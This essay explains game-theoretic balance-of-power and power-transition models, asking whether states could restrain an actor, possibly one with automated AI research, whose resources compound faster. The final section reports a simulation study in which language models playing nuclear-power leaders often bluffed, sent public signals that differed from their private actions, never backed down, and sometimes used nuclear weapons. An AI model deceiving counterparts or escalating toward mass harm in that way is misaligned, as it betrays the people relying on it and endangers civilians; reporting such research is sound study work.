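# Unequal growth and the balance of power: can others restrain an actor whose resources compound faster?

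## What static balance-of-power models say, and what compounding growth changes

No government stands above states to protect the weak, so each state must look after its own survival. Balance-of-power theory, one of the oldest ideas in the study of international relations, holds that states will do this by combining against any state that threatens to dominate the rest. In the 1980s several political scientists restated the theory using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They asked whether self-interested states with no common ruler can all survive, and under which distributions of power.

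In the basic versions of these models, states can seize resources from one another or hand them over, but the total amount of power stays fixed. Real economies grow, some faster than others, and a lasting difference in growth rates compounds. The prospect that AI systems could automate research makes this more pressing, because the first country or company to have such systems might add to its resources much faster than anyone else. Whether the others could restrain it depends in part on how much of the static theory still holds when resources grow.

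### The static model

*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) presents a model simple enough to work by hand. Each state holds some amount of a single resource, which determines who can defeat whom. The total, R, never changes. States can divide their resources into any amounts and transfer them to one another without loss. Every state knows what the others hold. In a fight, the larger side wins without losing any resources, and two equal sides deadlock.

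Leaders in the model want more resources, but they put survival first. Before they join an attack or an alliance, they consider what position it would leave them in. This foresight is the main source of restraint in the model, because a state that helps a strong partner conquer a third state may be the partner's next target.

A winning coalition is a group of states that together hold more than R/2. A state is predominant if it holds more than R/2 by itself, and so can defeat all the others combined. A state is essential if it belongs to at least one winning coalition that would lose without it. A state's size alone does not determine whether it is essential. Suppose four states hold 100, 100, 90 and 10, so that a coalition needs more than 150 to win. Any two of the larger states have enough, and none of them can win with only the smallest. The state with 10 is therefore not essential, and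 the others can divide up its resources without losing an ally they need.

Niou and Ordeshook distinguish two kinds of stability. Under system stability, no coalition can eliminate any state, though resources may change hands. Under resource stability, no coalition can change the present division of resources. They prove a theorem about each:

- A system is stable if and only if every state in it is essential.
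- The division of resources is stable only if one state holds exactly half.

Suppose five states hold 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units of resources. The total is 300, and a winning coalition needs more than 150. Every state is essential because the largest wins with any one partner and loses alone. If the largest state and a state with 50 plan to divide the resources of a state with 40 equally, the largest would end up with 140. The threatened state can make a better offer by ceding 30 to the largest, which then holds 150, and keeping 10 for itself.

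The largest state accepts because 150 is the most it can hope for. No partner would help it past that point, because the partner would then face a predominant state it could no longer resist. Once the largest state holds exactly half, it cannot beat the other four combined, 150 against 150, and each of the four knows that being the first to desert would shift the balance against itself. The largest state therefore has no reason to go on. The threatened state has given up three quarters of its resources to survive, and survival is all that system stability guarantees it.

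Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, modeled the same problem in parallel as a non-cooperative game, in which states move in turn and cannot sign enforceable agreements. He found that systems of two to five actors can be stable even when one state's gain is always another's loss, and that three-actor systems are, in a well-defined sense, the most stable. Among peaceful distributions of power, the more stable ones are unequal. This is broadly consistent with the earlier result about a state that holds exactly half the resources, and it conflicts with the common view that a balance of power requires states to be equally strong.

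Wagner also identified a weak point in the story of the 40 and the 30. Suppose two states attack a third, which fights one of them and leaves the other unopposed. The victim would do better to hand the unopposed attacker just enough to bring it to half of all resources, a point Wagner credits to Niou and the political scientist Robert Powell, who each raised it with him separately. But this works only if the other attacker can't respond before the transfer is complete. If it can, it will side with the victim, because it has as much to fear from a partner that grows too large. So even in this model, which has no growth, how much the victim keeps depends on how quickly an attacker can absorb resources and how long the others need to redirect theirs.

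The same logic suggests a risk in trying to stabilise a system by treaty. In Wagner's analysis, a greater ability to make binding agreements may reduce stability. Victims survive partly because attackers cannot trust one another over the spoils, and an enforceable agreement between the attackers would remove that protection.

These models do not describe the world directly. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, which presents a later non-cooperative version, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) compared their setting to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. They claimed only that there is at least one such world, however abstract, in which a balance of power ensures the sovereignty of every state. This leaves open which kinds of friction would make the result fail.

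### Letting resources grow

Balance-of-power theorists always acknowledged growth as an exception. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989), in a book that extends the model, define resource stability so that the distribution of wealth and power can still change when some economies are more vigorous than others. *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability* (2010), a chapter in the online edition of that book, opens with a similar idea from the theorist Arthur Burns: politics among more than two powers tends toward a stable equilibrium that only changes originating outside politics can upset. Horowitz (2001), in *The Balance of Power*, proved stronger guarantees than earlier models had. He showed that if some coalition is always available to deter any threat, as is traditionally assumed, even states that belong to no minimum winning coalition (a coalition that needs every member to win)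 lose no resources. He then listed economic growth, uncertainty, offensive technology and rigid alliances among the things that may make the mechanism fail.

The arithmetic is short. Let one actor hold A and all the others together hold B, and let A grow at rate g and B at rate h. After t years the ratio between them is

A(t)/B(t) = (A₀/B₀) × e^((g − h)t).

Only the growth gap, g − h, appears in the exponent. How fast the world as a whole grows makes no difference to the ratio. The actor holds half of everything when the ratio reaches 1. An actor that starts with 20% of resources starts at a ratio of 1 to 4, so it must gain a factor of 4, and it needs ln 4 divided by the gap. If it grows at 10% a year while the others grow at 2%, that is 1.386/0.08, or about 17 years. With a gap of 50 percentage points it is under 3 years. (These figures assume continuous compounding. If growth arrives once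 a year, the answers are about 18 years and, for 52% against 2%, about three and a half.)

Years until the actor holds half of all resources:

| Starting share | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 8 points | Gap of 20 points | Gap of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 147 | 37 | 15 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 110 | 27 | 11 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 69 | 17 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 20 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The time a faster-growing actor needs to reach half of total resources depends less on its starting share than on the gap in growth rates. An actor that starts with 5% needs only about twice as long as one that starts with 20%, while a gap four times as wide cuts the time to a quarter. These figures assume constant growth rates. Under superexponential growth, where the actor's percentage growth rate itself rises over time, it would reach half sooner still.

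Observers can also easily misjudge when an actor's share will reach half. Doran's *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle* studies how states' shares of total power rise and fall over long periods. A state's share rises whenever the state grows faster than the system as a whole. Even at constant growth rates, the rise accelerates for a time and then slows as the share nears the limits of the system. In the two-sided case above, the curve is logistic and steepest at one half. At an 8-point growth gap, the actor gains about 1.3 percentage points of share a year when it holds 20%, and 2 points a year when it holds 50%. An observer who projected the pace at 20% forward in a straight line would expect the actor to reach half after about 23 years, which is about six years too late.

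Doran argues that every rising state eventually meets an upper limit, often because smaller states begin to grow faster. That may well be what has usually happened, but it is an observation about which states grow fastest. If the leader keeps growing faster than the others, the limit comes too late to help, because the leader's share starts to rise more slowly only once it is already predominant.

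What becomes of the two theorems? Take four states with 75 each, and let one of them grow 8 points faster than the other three. It reaches half after nearly 14 years. Until that moment every state remains essential, because the growing state still needs a partner to win and any of the others will do. Just past half it needs nobody, and the other three all cease to be essential at once. The condition for system stability therefore holds, with no sign of strain, up to the instant at which it fails for everyone but the leader. (Growth can also endanger a state that merely falls behind. If three of the four grow slightly faster than the fourth, any two of the three soon outweigh the remaining pair, and the laggard is no longer essential.)

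Resource stability is less robust to unequal growth. In the static model, the only division of resources that can last is one in which a single state holds exactly half, and even the smallest growth gap in that state's favour ends it. In the example of five states with 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40, suppose that the largest also grows 8 points faster than the rest. Left alone, it would become predominant in about five years. In the static case, the threatened state saves itself by ceding 30 to the largest, but with unequal growth that transfer makes the largest predominant as soon as any growth arrives. A far-sighted state would see that the concession hastens its own end and refuse to offer it, but it has no alternative, since its 40 cannot lift any other state to half.

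### A threat in a rate

An actor's stock is the resources it has now, and its rate is how fast it adds to them. In the static model, danger comes only from stocks, so the remedy is to redistribute them. That remedy is weaker against an actor that grows faster than the others. Suppose a coalition destroys half of the fast grower's resources but leaves its growth gap intact. This delays the fast grower by ln 2 divided by the gap, whatever its starting share. The delay is almost nine years if the gap is 8 percentage points, but less than a year and a half if it is 50 points, after which the coalition would have to do it again. Halving the gap instead would double the time the coalition has left.

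Threats of this kind are also hard to time. While the fast grower is small, the others can easily defeat it, but it has given them little reason to fight, and the case against it rests on a forecast. By the time the forecast has come true, they can no longer act on it. This situation can lead to preventive war, a war begun now to avoid a worse position later. *Preventive war* (2010), another chapter of the same book, traces the idea back to Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and Sparta's fear of it. On this view, projected imbalances may cause conflict as much as present ones do.

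In *Preventive War*, Levy defines the term narrowly as the use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in relative military power. He separates it from preemption, in which a state that would rather avoid war expects an imminent attack and strikes to gain the advantage of moving first. A state that fights preventively wants war soon, even if it faces no imminent attack, because it expects a worse war later.

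Both the size and the speed of the shift affect that choice. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* argues that the strength of the preventive motive depends on, among other things, how fast leaders expect their state to decline and how far behind they expect it to end up. Levy later gave two reasons why speed may matter. Leaders cannot observe how large a rival's final advantage will be, so they take the pace of the change as a clue to it. A fast shift also leaves a state less time to arm, find allies or reach a settlement, and the fewer of these it can manage, the more likely it is to turn to force.

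He offers these as hypotheses, and they do not always hold. For example, the United States did not attack to stop the Soviet Union or China from acquiring nuclear weapons. The static model leaves out the losses from war, and a state that fights preventively may weaken itself and become vulnerable to a third power. Prevention can also be less tempting in a system with several strong states, because a declining state has a better chance of finding allies to deter its rival later.

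Dangerous shifts in power can also be sudden. Levy cites the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway, which Japan expected to strengthen Russia in East Asia and which contributed to Japan's decision for war in 1904. A technical breakthrough may likewise cause a jump in an actor's resources without a lasting change in their growth rate. A single measure of resources hides such differences, and states do not all fear the same thing. In the mid-1930s, France worried most about the German army and Britain about German air power.

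The arithmetic still helps show which choices are open to a threatened state. In seventeen years, a state can build an army or negotiate an alliance, and perhaps find out whether the forecast was right. In under three years it can do very little of that, and if it waits to be sure of the forecast, it may use up most of the time it has left.

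## The case that threatened states can block a fast grower in advance

States can act against a faster-growing rival before it is too strong to stop. As long as it holds less than half of all resources, the others can defeat it together, and they can use their combined majority to change what happens next. In *Preventive War and the Balance of Power*, Niou and Ordeshook (1987) added resource growth between periods to their static model and asked whether acting early in this way would be enough to restrain the rival.

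The 1987 paper concludes that differences in growth can threaten a state's survival, but that the threatened states have several ways to combine, only some of which involve a preventive war. This is a milder view than that of the many writers who have expected unequal growth to end in war. The geographer Halford Mackinder, quoted in the 1989 book's chapter on preventive war, traced the great wars of history, directly or indirectly, to "the unequal growth of nations".

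### Defence now or growth later

The model has two periods. In the first, each state divides its resources between defence and investment. Invested resources cannot protect the state during that period, but they grow at rate w by the second. A state that starts with r and invests x therefore ends up with r + wx. If w is 4, each unit invested becomes five.

Every state invests as much as it can while keeping back enough to remain essential. Under Niou and Ordeshook's Theorem 3, a system that starts out stable has exactly one investment equilibrium, a set of investments that no state would want to change on its own.

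If four states have 120, 80, 60 and 40 units of resources, in equilibrium each keeps 40 for defence and invests the rest. The smallest state therefore invests nothing. If one state kept only 30 while the others kept 40, any two of the others would hold 80 of the 150 units available for defence. They could win without the state that kept 30, so no coalition would need it.

With w = 4 for everyone, the second period looks like this:

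| State | Resources now | Kept for defence | Invested | Resources next period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 40 | 80 | 440 | 267% |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 240 | 200% |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 140 | 133% |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0% |

The total rises from 300 to 860, and state 1's share rises from 40% to 51%. State 1 has become predominant even though every state earned the same return on its investment. In this example, unequal starting resources are enough to produce unequal growth, because defence takes a larger share of a small state's resources. Each state spends 40 units on defence, which is a third of what state 1 has and all of what state 4 has. State 1 can therefore invest 80, while the other three together can invest only 60.

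State 1 becomes predominant if w is above 3. In the second period it holds 120 + 80w and the others together hold 180 + 60w. The two are equal when 20w = 60, or w = 3, at which point each side holds 360. If the other three could together invest as much as state 1, it would stay below half of the total however high w was.

Since w is the growth over a whole period, the threshold alone doesn't determine how many years the others have. At w = 3, an investment quadruples, which takes about 14 years at 10% a year and less than three years at 50%.

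### Why the others can prevent it

The table shows what happens if no state responds to the forecast. But states in the model can foresee the second period, and Niou and Ordeshook conclude in their Remark 8 that no state can become predominant if the system starts out stable. The states that would suffer from another's predominance still hold a majority of the resources in the first period and can act then. In the example, states 2, 3 and 4 hold 180 of the 300 units, and 120 of the 160 units left for defence once state 1 has put 80 into investment.

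They may not need to fight. Suppose state 1 hands 10 units to state 2, which leaves the four with 110, 90, 60 and 40. If each again invests everything above 40, they reach the second period with 390, 290, 140 and 40, and state 1 holds 45% of the total. In fact, a transfer of just over 2 units would keep it below half. State 1 has good reason to pay so little, because the alternative is a fight against a larger coalition. The transfer also happens at once, so nobody has to trust a promise of future restraint. (Bargaining models with only two states are less hopeful, largely because their deals depend on such promises.)

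The blocking coalition can also include the fast grower. In one outcome Niou and Ordeshook consider, states 1, 2 and 3 divide up state 4. States 2 and 3 hold only 140 between them, less than half of the total, so they cannot do this without state 1. If state 2 takes 30 and state 3 takes 10, the three survivors hold 120, 110 and 70. With w = 4, state 1 then ends up with less than half of the total no matter how much the survivors keep for defence, as long as each keeps the same amount. State 1 gains no resources from this split, but it avoids an attack by the other three.

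For the outcome in their paper, Niou and Ordeshook print a second-period total of 420 for state 1, but their formula gives 520. This looks like a slip, and it does not affect the argument because state 1 stays below half either way.

Without growth, state 4, which was essential at the start, would have survived by ceding 30 to state 1. With growth, that concession would put state 1 on course for predominance. Remark 8 therefore guarantees less than system stability does. It rules out a single dominant state, but the other states may have to sacrifice one of their number to prevent dominance.

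### When the smaller states lose anyway

Niou and Ordeshook give another example in which smaller states cannot save themselves. Five states hold 60, 60, 60, 30 and 30, and a winning coalition needs more than 120. Two large states together hold exactly 120, so they need a third partner, which makes both small states essential.

Any growth upsets this. If every state keeps the same amount for defence, two large states will hold more than half of the resources in the second period. They will then no longer need a small partner and can divide up the small states.

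The small states can see this coming but lack the resources to stop it. With one large ally they hold 120, which is enough only for a deadlock. To win they would need two large allies, and each large state can expect a share of the small states' resources if it waits. Here several large states threaten the small ones at once, and none of them has to become predominant to do so.

Threats can also prevent growth altogether, as Niou and Ordeshook note in Remark 7. A state that fears an attack may have to keep all its resources for defence. If all four states in the first example did so, none would gain on the others, but their total would stay at 300 instead of rising to 860. They would give up 560 units of growth, nearly twice what they started with, to preserve the balance.

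Niou and Ordeshook also acknowledge a historical counterexample. Ch'in, now usually spelled Qin, was one of the Warring States of ancient China. By 221 BC it had conquered all its major rivals and founded the first Chinese empire. If those rivals had behaved like the states in the model, they would have combined against Ch'in while they still could. The case shows that states can fail to block a rival even when their survival depends on it. It does not refute Remark 8, which applies only to states that meet the model's assumptions.

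### What the result depends on

The argument depends mainly on four assumptions: states can transfer resources without loss, they know what resources everyone has and how fast those will grow, they lose nothing by acting against a rival, and the first period is long enough for a coalition to form and complete its action.

Later work suggests that problems arise when fighting is costly and each state knows only its own costs. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos 2026) models a great power and its partners defending the status quo against a challenger. Their deterrence can weaken because partners free ride, leaving others to bear the costs of fighting, or because the defenders doubt one another's willingness to fight. Which problem arises depends on how far the great power dominates the coalition.

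Making war more rewarding for the great power strengthens deterrence, but it also encourages the partners to free ride. Depending on how dominant the great power is, a larger or more capable coalition can deter it less well than a smaller one. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, 180 units always beat 120. But if states 3 and 4 each hope the other will fight, state 1 may never face all 180.

A coalition that does act may not last. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* reports that in 12 of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, at least two members later went to war with each other. In the paper's model, shifts of power among the winners can undermine their settlement, though a defeated state that remains powerful and wants to overturn the settlement can help hold them together. Blocking a fast grower can raise the same problem, because taking its resources usually makes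 some other state stronger. The two-period model ends before any state has to deal with that.

*Intervention and Peace* (2017) argues that outside powers can prop up weak parties for a long time, perhaps indefinitely, but that this often leads to a bloody conflict that lasts for decades. Its examples include the Vietnam War and the conflict between Israel and its Arab neighbours. It describes wars without outside intervention, such as the American Civil War, as typically short. In a model where fights are instant and cause no losses, preserving a balance does not lead to these long, bloody conflicts.

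None of these works concerns AI, so applying the four assumptions to a world where the decisive resource is know-how or computing power requires analysis that goes beyond them. The results differ for the two resources.

Redistribution is less effective when the resource is know-how, because a coalition can copy a leader's know-how but can hardly take it away. Moving 10 units from a leader to a follower narrows the difference between them by 20, whereas copying 10 units narrows it by only 10 and leaves the leader just as strong. Computing power is closer to the resource in the model, because chips are physical objects that someone can hand over or seize. But chips also need electricity, software and skilled staff, so a transfer would probably lose some of their value, and destroying them may be easier than sharing them out.

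**Information.** Large data centres are hard to hide, so rivals can at least roughly estimate a leader's computing power. They will find it much harder to tell how efficiently the leader uses it, or whether it has made a discovery that will speed up its research. A coalition would need to know both of these things to forecast the leader's growth.

In the model, a state with less than half of all resources is helpless against the rest. A real leader that had nuclear weapons, or supplied goods its rivals could not easily replace, could impose heavy losses even on a coalition that was certain to win. The model's assumption can therefore fail whether the fast-growing resource is know-how or computing power, because it depends on what else the leader has.

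Whether threatened states have enough time to block the leader depends on how fast it grows and how quickly they organise. Neither depends much on whether the resource is know-how or chips, although growth based on know-how may come in jumps that leave less warning.

In the model, a state must also weaken its defence in order to grow, which helps the coalition. State 1 has only 40 of its 120 units available for defence while its investment matures. An AI leader might not face this trade-off. The same research could improve its weapons and its economy together, and it might be able to switch computing power between uses at short notice. The other states would then face 120 units instead of 40. They would still have a majority, but a much narrower one, of 180 to 120.

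So the assumption of free transfer fails for know-how and holds only in part for computing power. The assumption of full information is doubtful for both, especially know-how. The central point of Remark 8 still stands, because the threatened states hold a majority today. But it is doubtful whether they can use that advantage accurately enough, and with small enough losses, to stop the leader without starting a larger war.

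### Longer contests

A two-period model is enough to show that blocking is possible, but it leaves out what happens when states face the same choice repeatedly. Results in this literature depend heavily on changes over time. *Multilateral War Bargaining* (Krainin 2014) finds that players always avoid war in a model with no dynamics and no hidden information. The threat of war still shapes which alliances they form. A stronger ally makes it easier to threaten an outsider but also demands a larger share of the alliance's gains.

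Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, model any number of fully informed countries. Each country's military strength changes over time, partly at random and partly in response to how much the countries choose to consume. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads through the whole system.

This seems to conflict with Niou and Ordeshook's result, in which concern for the future protects everyone. The results probably differ because the costs of a war end, while the benefit of removing a rival lasts. The more weight a country gives to the future, the more attractive such a war becomes. In a model with only two periods, the future is too short for this to matter much.

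Krainin and Wiseman also find that two things help countries with limited patience stay at peace: equal military strength, or some mechanism that preserves existing inequalities. Equality concerns current levels of strength, while the second condition is closer to one on growth rates, since a gap between two countries is less dangerous if both expect it to stay the same. The number of countries has no consistent effect, so a fast grower's rivals cannot assume they are safer merely because there are more of them.

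Conquest can itself be a source of compounding growth. Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017), in *The Strategy of Conquest*, model a network of kingdoms whose rulers fight their neighbours one at a time. The winner takes everything the loser had and can use it in the next war. Much depends on how far greater resources improve the chance of victory. Suppose rulers A and B hold x_A and x_B, and A is the richer. If p is A's chance of winning, A gains on average from a fight when

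(x_A + x_B) × p > x_A.

Dziubiński and colleagues call a technology of war "rich rewarding" when this holds. One common formula sets A's probability of winning, p, to x_A^γ / (x_A^γ + x_B^γ), where a higher γ means that an advantage in resources counts for more. The condition holds when γ is above 1. For example, if γ is 2, a ruler with 60 who attacks a ruler with 40 wins about 69% of the time and ends up with about 69 on average. If γ is one half, the same ruler wins about 55% of the time, ends up with about 55 on average, and would do better not to attack.

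When war is "rich rewarding", meaning that the richer side gains on average from a fight, and there are at least three kingdoms, every ruler wants to attack a neighbour as soon as possible. The richest ruler has reason to fight all the others in turn. The others foresee this, and even the poorest would rather fight now than face a larger enemy later. If the network of neighbours connects all the kingdoms, the fighting stops only when one ruler is left.

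This seems to contradict Niou and Ordeshook. Their rule that the larger side always wins is an extreme case of a rich-rewarding technology, but no state becomes predominant in their model. The main difference is that rulers in the basic version of *The Strategy of Conquest* cannot form coalitions or buy off an attacker with part of their resources. When Dziubiński and colleagues let the other rulers pool their resources in defence against an active ruler, they find that a balance of power can restrain aggression and limit hegemony in some circumstances. Comparing the two models suggests that much of the protection comes from the ability to form coalitions, and that foresight without that ability can make matters worse.

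Another restraint is that fighting can destroy some of the resources at stake. When it does, a richer ruler will attack a poorer one only if the gap in their wealth is neither too small nor too large. A close fight is too risky, and a very poor victim has too little to justify the losses. Some poor kingdoms can therefore survive as buffers between strong ones.

Peace is also possible when war is not very rewarding, but in this case a single very rich kingdom becomes a prize that all the others want to fight for, and the contest again ends with one ruler. Other kingdoms might therefore attack a fast grower long before it could threaten them.

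In the published version of their paper, Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2021) describe a first phase in which the eventual winner grows gradually and its success is uncertain, followed by rapid expansion. They consider this pattern consistent with the rise of Ch'in, the first Chinese empire. It may help explain why rivals fail to combine in time. In the first phase they cannot be sure which kingdom to block, and by the second its growth has accelerated. But a fit with one historical case is only suggestive, and other causes could produce the same pattern.

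### The time available for blocking

The longer models give reason to doubt that states will block a fast grower peacefully, or at all. In these models, a coalition still needs more resources than its target to block it by force, and the gap between their growth rates determines how long the coalition keeps that advantage.

Not everyone has to join for the coalition to win, but each absence leaves it less time. If states with a third of the others' resources stay neutral, the fast grower has to match only the remaining two thirds, and it gets there sooner by ln 1.5 divided by the gap in growth rates. Starting from 20% of all resources, it would need about 12 years instead of 17 with an 8-point gap, and about two years instead of almost three with a 50-point gap. If it starts from 40%, the coalition has no time, because two thirds of the remaining 60% is also 40%.

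Even a complete coalition needs time to agree on the threat, settle who will bear the costs and carry out its plan. If all this takes T years, it must begin before the fast grower's share reaches

1 / (1 + e^(gap × T)).

To be ready before the target holds half of all resources, the coalition must begin while the target's share is no higher than the level in the table. These levels assume that growth rates stay constant and that the others all take part.

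| Time the coalition needs | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 8 points | Gap of 20 points | Gap of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49.5% | 48% | 45% | 38% |
| 3 years | 48.5% | 44% | 35% | 18% |
| 5 years | 47.5% | 40% | 27% | 8% |
| 10 years | 45% | 31% | 12% | 0.7% |

If the gap in growth rates is 2 points, a coalition that needs ten years to prepare can wait until its rival holds close to half of total resources. A coalition that needs only five years has to begin when the rival holds about 8% if the gap is 50 points. Several other states may well be larger then, and it would be hard to persuade anyone that this state was the one to stop.

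Acting in time once may not be enough either. In the four-state example, a transfer of 10 units keeps state 1 at 45% in the second period, but state 1 is then larger relative to the others than it was at the start. If growth continued, the other states would have to demand another transfer, and their margin would be smaller. A coalition that relies on transfers therefore has to stay united for as long as the growth gap lasts.

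## The case that overtaking leads to war: power transition theory

Power transition theory gives alliances much less weight than the models of blocking do, which rely on them. The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed the theory in 1958. It holds that states gain power mainly by growing at home, and that a major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the strongest state and overtakes it.

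### Why overtaking may be dangerous

In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler (1980) criticise balance-of-power writers for treating a state's own resources as nearly fixed, which would mean a state could gain strength only by finding allies or breaking up a rival's alliance. They trace most differences in power to population and development. A large population gives a country potential power, which it realises as its economy becomes more productive and its government gets better at drawing on people and money. Because countries develop at different times, a populous latecomer can pass an established leader without conquering anyone.

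In power transition theory, states form a pyramid, with the dominant state at the top and the other great powers just below it. The international order mostly benefits the dominant state and its supporters. States that grew strong later had no part in creating the order and receive few of its advantages. Such a state has a grievance, and when it is near parity with the dominant state, it also has a realistic chance of winning a war. A rising state that is content with the order has much less reason to fight.

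Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, divide a power transition into five stages. At first the leader is so far ahead that the challenger gives in to its demands. As the challenger closes in, it can resist demands but not impose its own, and the leader has little reason to attack because it already has the order it wants. At parity either side may start a war, though peace is also possible. Once the challenger is slightly ahead, it can press for changes that the old leader may still resist. War becomes unlikely again when the challenger is so far ahead that the old leader yields. In power transition theory, a leader far stronger than everyone else is a source of peace, whereas in balance-of-power theory it is the great danger.

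Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) makes a related argument, which *Escalation to world war* (Houweling and Siccama, 1992) summarises as a cycle that starts with the dominant state. That state expands until further expansion brings no net benefit. It then has an interest in stability, so it provides other states with free trade and monetary order until the cost becomes too high. Meanwhile, power shifts to other states under a "law of uneven growth", and the order fits the distribution of power less and less. A great war then produces a new leader, and the cycle begins again. An essay in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs* describes the peaceful alternative in theories of this kind, in which the declining leader cedes influence until the challenger's standing matches its power.

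### How often overtaking has led to war

*The War Ledger* tests power transition theory against two rivals: balance-of-power theory and collective security, the idea that all states should unite against any aggressor. The book's dataset, *War Ledger Data, 1870-1974* (1986), includes international conflicts in which major powers took an active part. Kugler and Zagare report that wars on the scale of the two world wars broke out only when a challenger was near parity and overtaking, but that only half of the recorded transitions among major powers led to a major war. On this evidence, overtaking may be necessary for the largest wars, but it is not sufficient. Wars of that size are so rare that reclassifying one or two cases could change the result.

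Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, raised "very serious objections" to how Organski and Kugler had run their test. For their own test, they divided the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight periods of roughly 20 years and counted each pair of major powers once per period, which gave 119 cases. They recorded whether one power overtook the other during the period and whether the two fought. They then repeated the test with only the three or four strongest powers.

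Pairs that went to war, using a 20% difference in capabilities to separate equal from unequal pairs:

| Relation between the two powers | All major powers | Three or four strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 17 of 75 (23%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Equal, no overtaking | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| One overtakes the other | 12 of 26 (46%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

War was roughly twice as frequent among pairs in which one power overtook the other, although more than half of these pairs stayed at peace. Two powers that stayed level with each other seemed no more likely to fight than a strong one and a weak one, which supports the theory's emphasis on growth.

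The 119 cases provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because a world war counts once for each pair of major powers that fought in it. The test also counts an overtaking that comes after the war, as long as both fall within the same 20 years or so. And a state that joins the list of major powers counts as having overtaken every member it outranks. China joined in 1950, the year it entered the Korean War, so this classification rule accounts for some of the overlap between overtaking and war.

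Doran's rival power cycle theory does at least as well. In this theory, the danger comes at turning points in a state's own share of power, such as when a long rise begins to slow. Among the 36 cases involving the strongest powers, Houweling and Siccama found war in 11 of the 20 with such a turning point and in none of the 16 without one. This result is not exactly comparable with the test of overtaking, because it counts a state's war against any major power, while the overtaking test counts only wars between the two states compared.

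### Whether the speed of the shift matters

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Kim and Morrow (1992) doubt that parity has any special importance. They argue that a predictable shift should have the same effect on demands for change whether it takes the rising state to 70%, 100% or 130% of the declining state's strength. The declining state can make concessions along the way, so grievances should not build up enough to cause a major war.

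In their model, war happens only if both states prefer to fight. *War and Power*, a set of lecture notes, works through a version of it in which two states dispute something they can divide, such as territory. A war fixes their shares for the rest of the transition, and the average result depends on how strong each state is when the war begins. If the declining state gives way instead, it avoids the cost of war, but its share keeps shrinking along with its strength. It therefore resists only as long as the losses still ahead of it exceed the cost of fighting. Let time run from −1 to 1, with parity at 0. A declining state that is indifferent to risk stops resisting at

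t = 1 − √(12C/γ),

where C is the cost of war and γ measures how fast relative power is shifting. A faster shift makes the declining state resist for longer, because it has more to lose by giving way.

The rising state has to choose between fighting now and waiting until its rival gives in, and the speed of the transition affects this choice. Suppose, for example, that the rising state is also indifferent to risk and starts with 20% of the disputed territory, and that war costs each side 2.5% of what all the territory is worth over the whole transition.

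| Share the rising state could expect from war, from start to end of the transition | Declining state resists until | Rising state prefers war to waiting? |
|---|---|---|
| 47% to 53% (slow) | 13% of the way through | No |
| 43% to 57% (medium) | 39% of the way through | Yes, at the start |
| 37% to 63% (fast) | 57% of the way through | No |

In this example, only the medium shift leads to war. If the shift is slow, the rising state soon gets what it wants without fighting. If the shift is fast, the rising state would have to wait longer, but fighting early would commit it to a much worse division than it could get later. Kim and Morrow's own calculations also show that speed has opposing effects. For most of the values they tried, the rising state was less willing to fight when it grew faster, but more willing when its rival resisted for longer.

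Kim and Morrow also doubt that transitions cause major wars directly, since no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. In their view, a transition can cause a small war, which may grow as other major powers intervene over linked disputes of their own. They give the example of the First World War, which began when Austria declared war on Serbia.

### Who is dissatisfied, and who attacks

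Organski and Kugler mainly measured power by a country's total output. This can mislead when a state's strength depends on technology or allies that its output does not reflect. Kim and Morrow concluded from their statistical analysis that any measure of a state's strength must include its allies' support. A declining state is likely to look for allies, so the real transition may come after its rival passes it in domestic resources.

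Organski and Kugler address part of this problem later in *The War Ledger*, where they add a measure of how well a government can mobilise its country's resources and find that it helps predict who wins wars. Houweling and Siccama also found the overtaking pattern with a different index of power, so the pattern does not depend on using output alone to measure power.

Dissatisfaction is harder to measure. Power transition theorists say the United States overtook Britain without a war because it was broadly content with the existing order. That explanation is hard to test if the best evidence of contentment is that no war followed. Houweling and Siccama knew of no study of how states in transition had described their own position at the time. They add that people usually discover what they are fighting for only once the war has begun. Later researchers have tried to measure dissatisfaction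 in advance, for instance by comparing a challenger's alliances with the leader's. This is a better test, though a state's alliances may reflect its fears more than its view of the international order.

Power transition theorists also disagree about who starts the war. *The War Ledger* names the weaker side as the more likely aggressor, which suggests that the challenger attacks before it overtakes the leader. In Kugler and Zagare's stages, either side may attack at parity, and the challenger attacks once it is slightly ahead. Preventive-war reasoning implies that the declining leader attacks first. *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts* (DiCicco and Levy, 1999) judged that research on power transitions had generally made progress but was weak on timing, initiation and causes. These are serious gaps for a state deciding whom to deter and when.

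There have been few power transitions in history, and simulation is one way to get more cases. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total, across seven kinds of crisis. Payne asked, among other things, whether the models would behave as power transition theory predicts rising and declining powers will. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

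The models often bluffed. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Some used nuclear weapons, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare.

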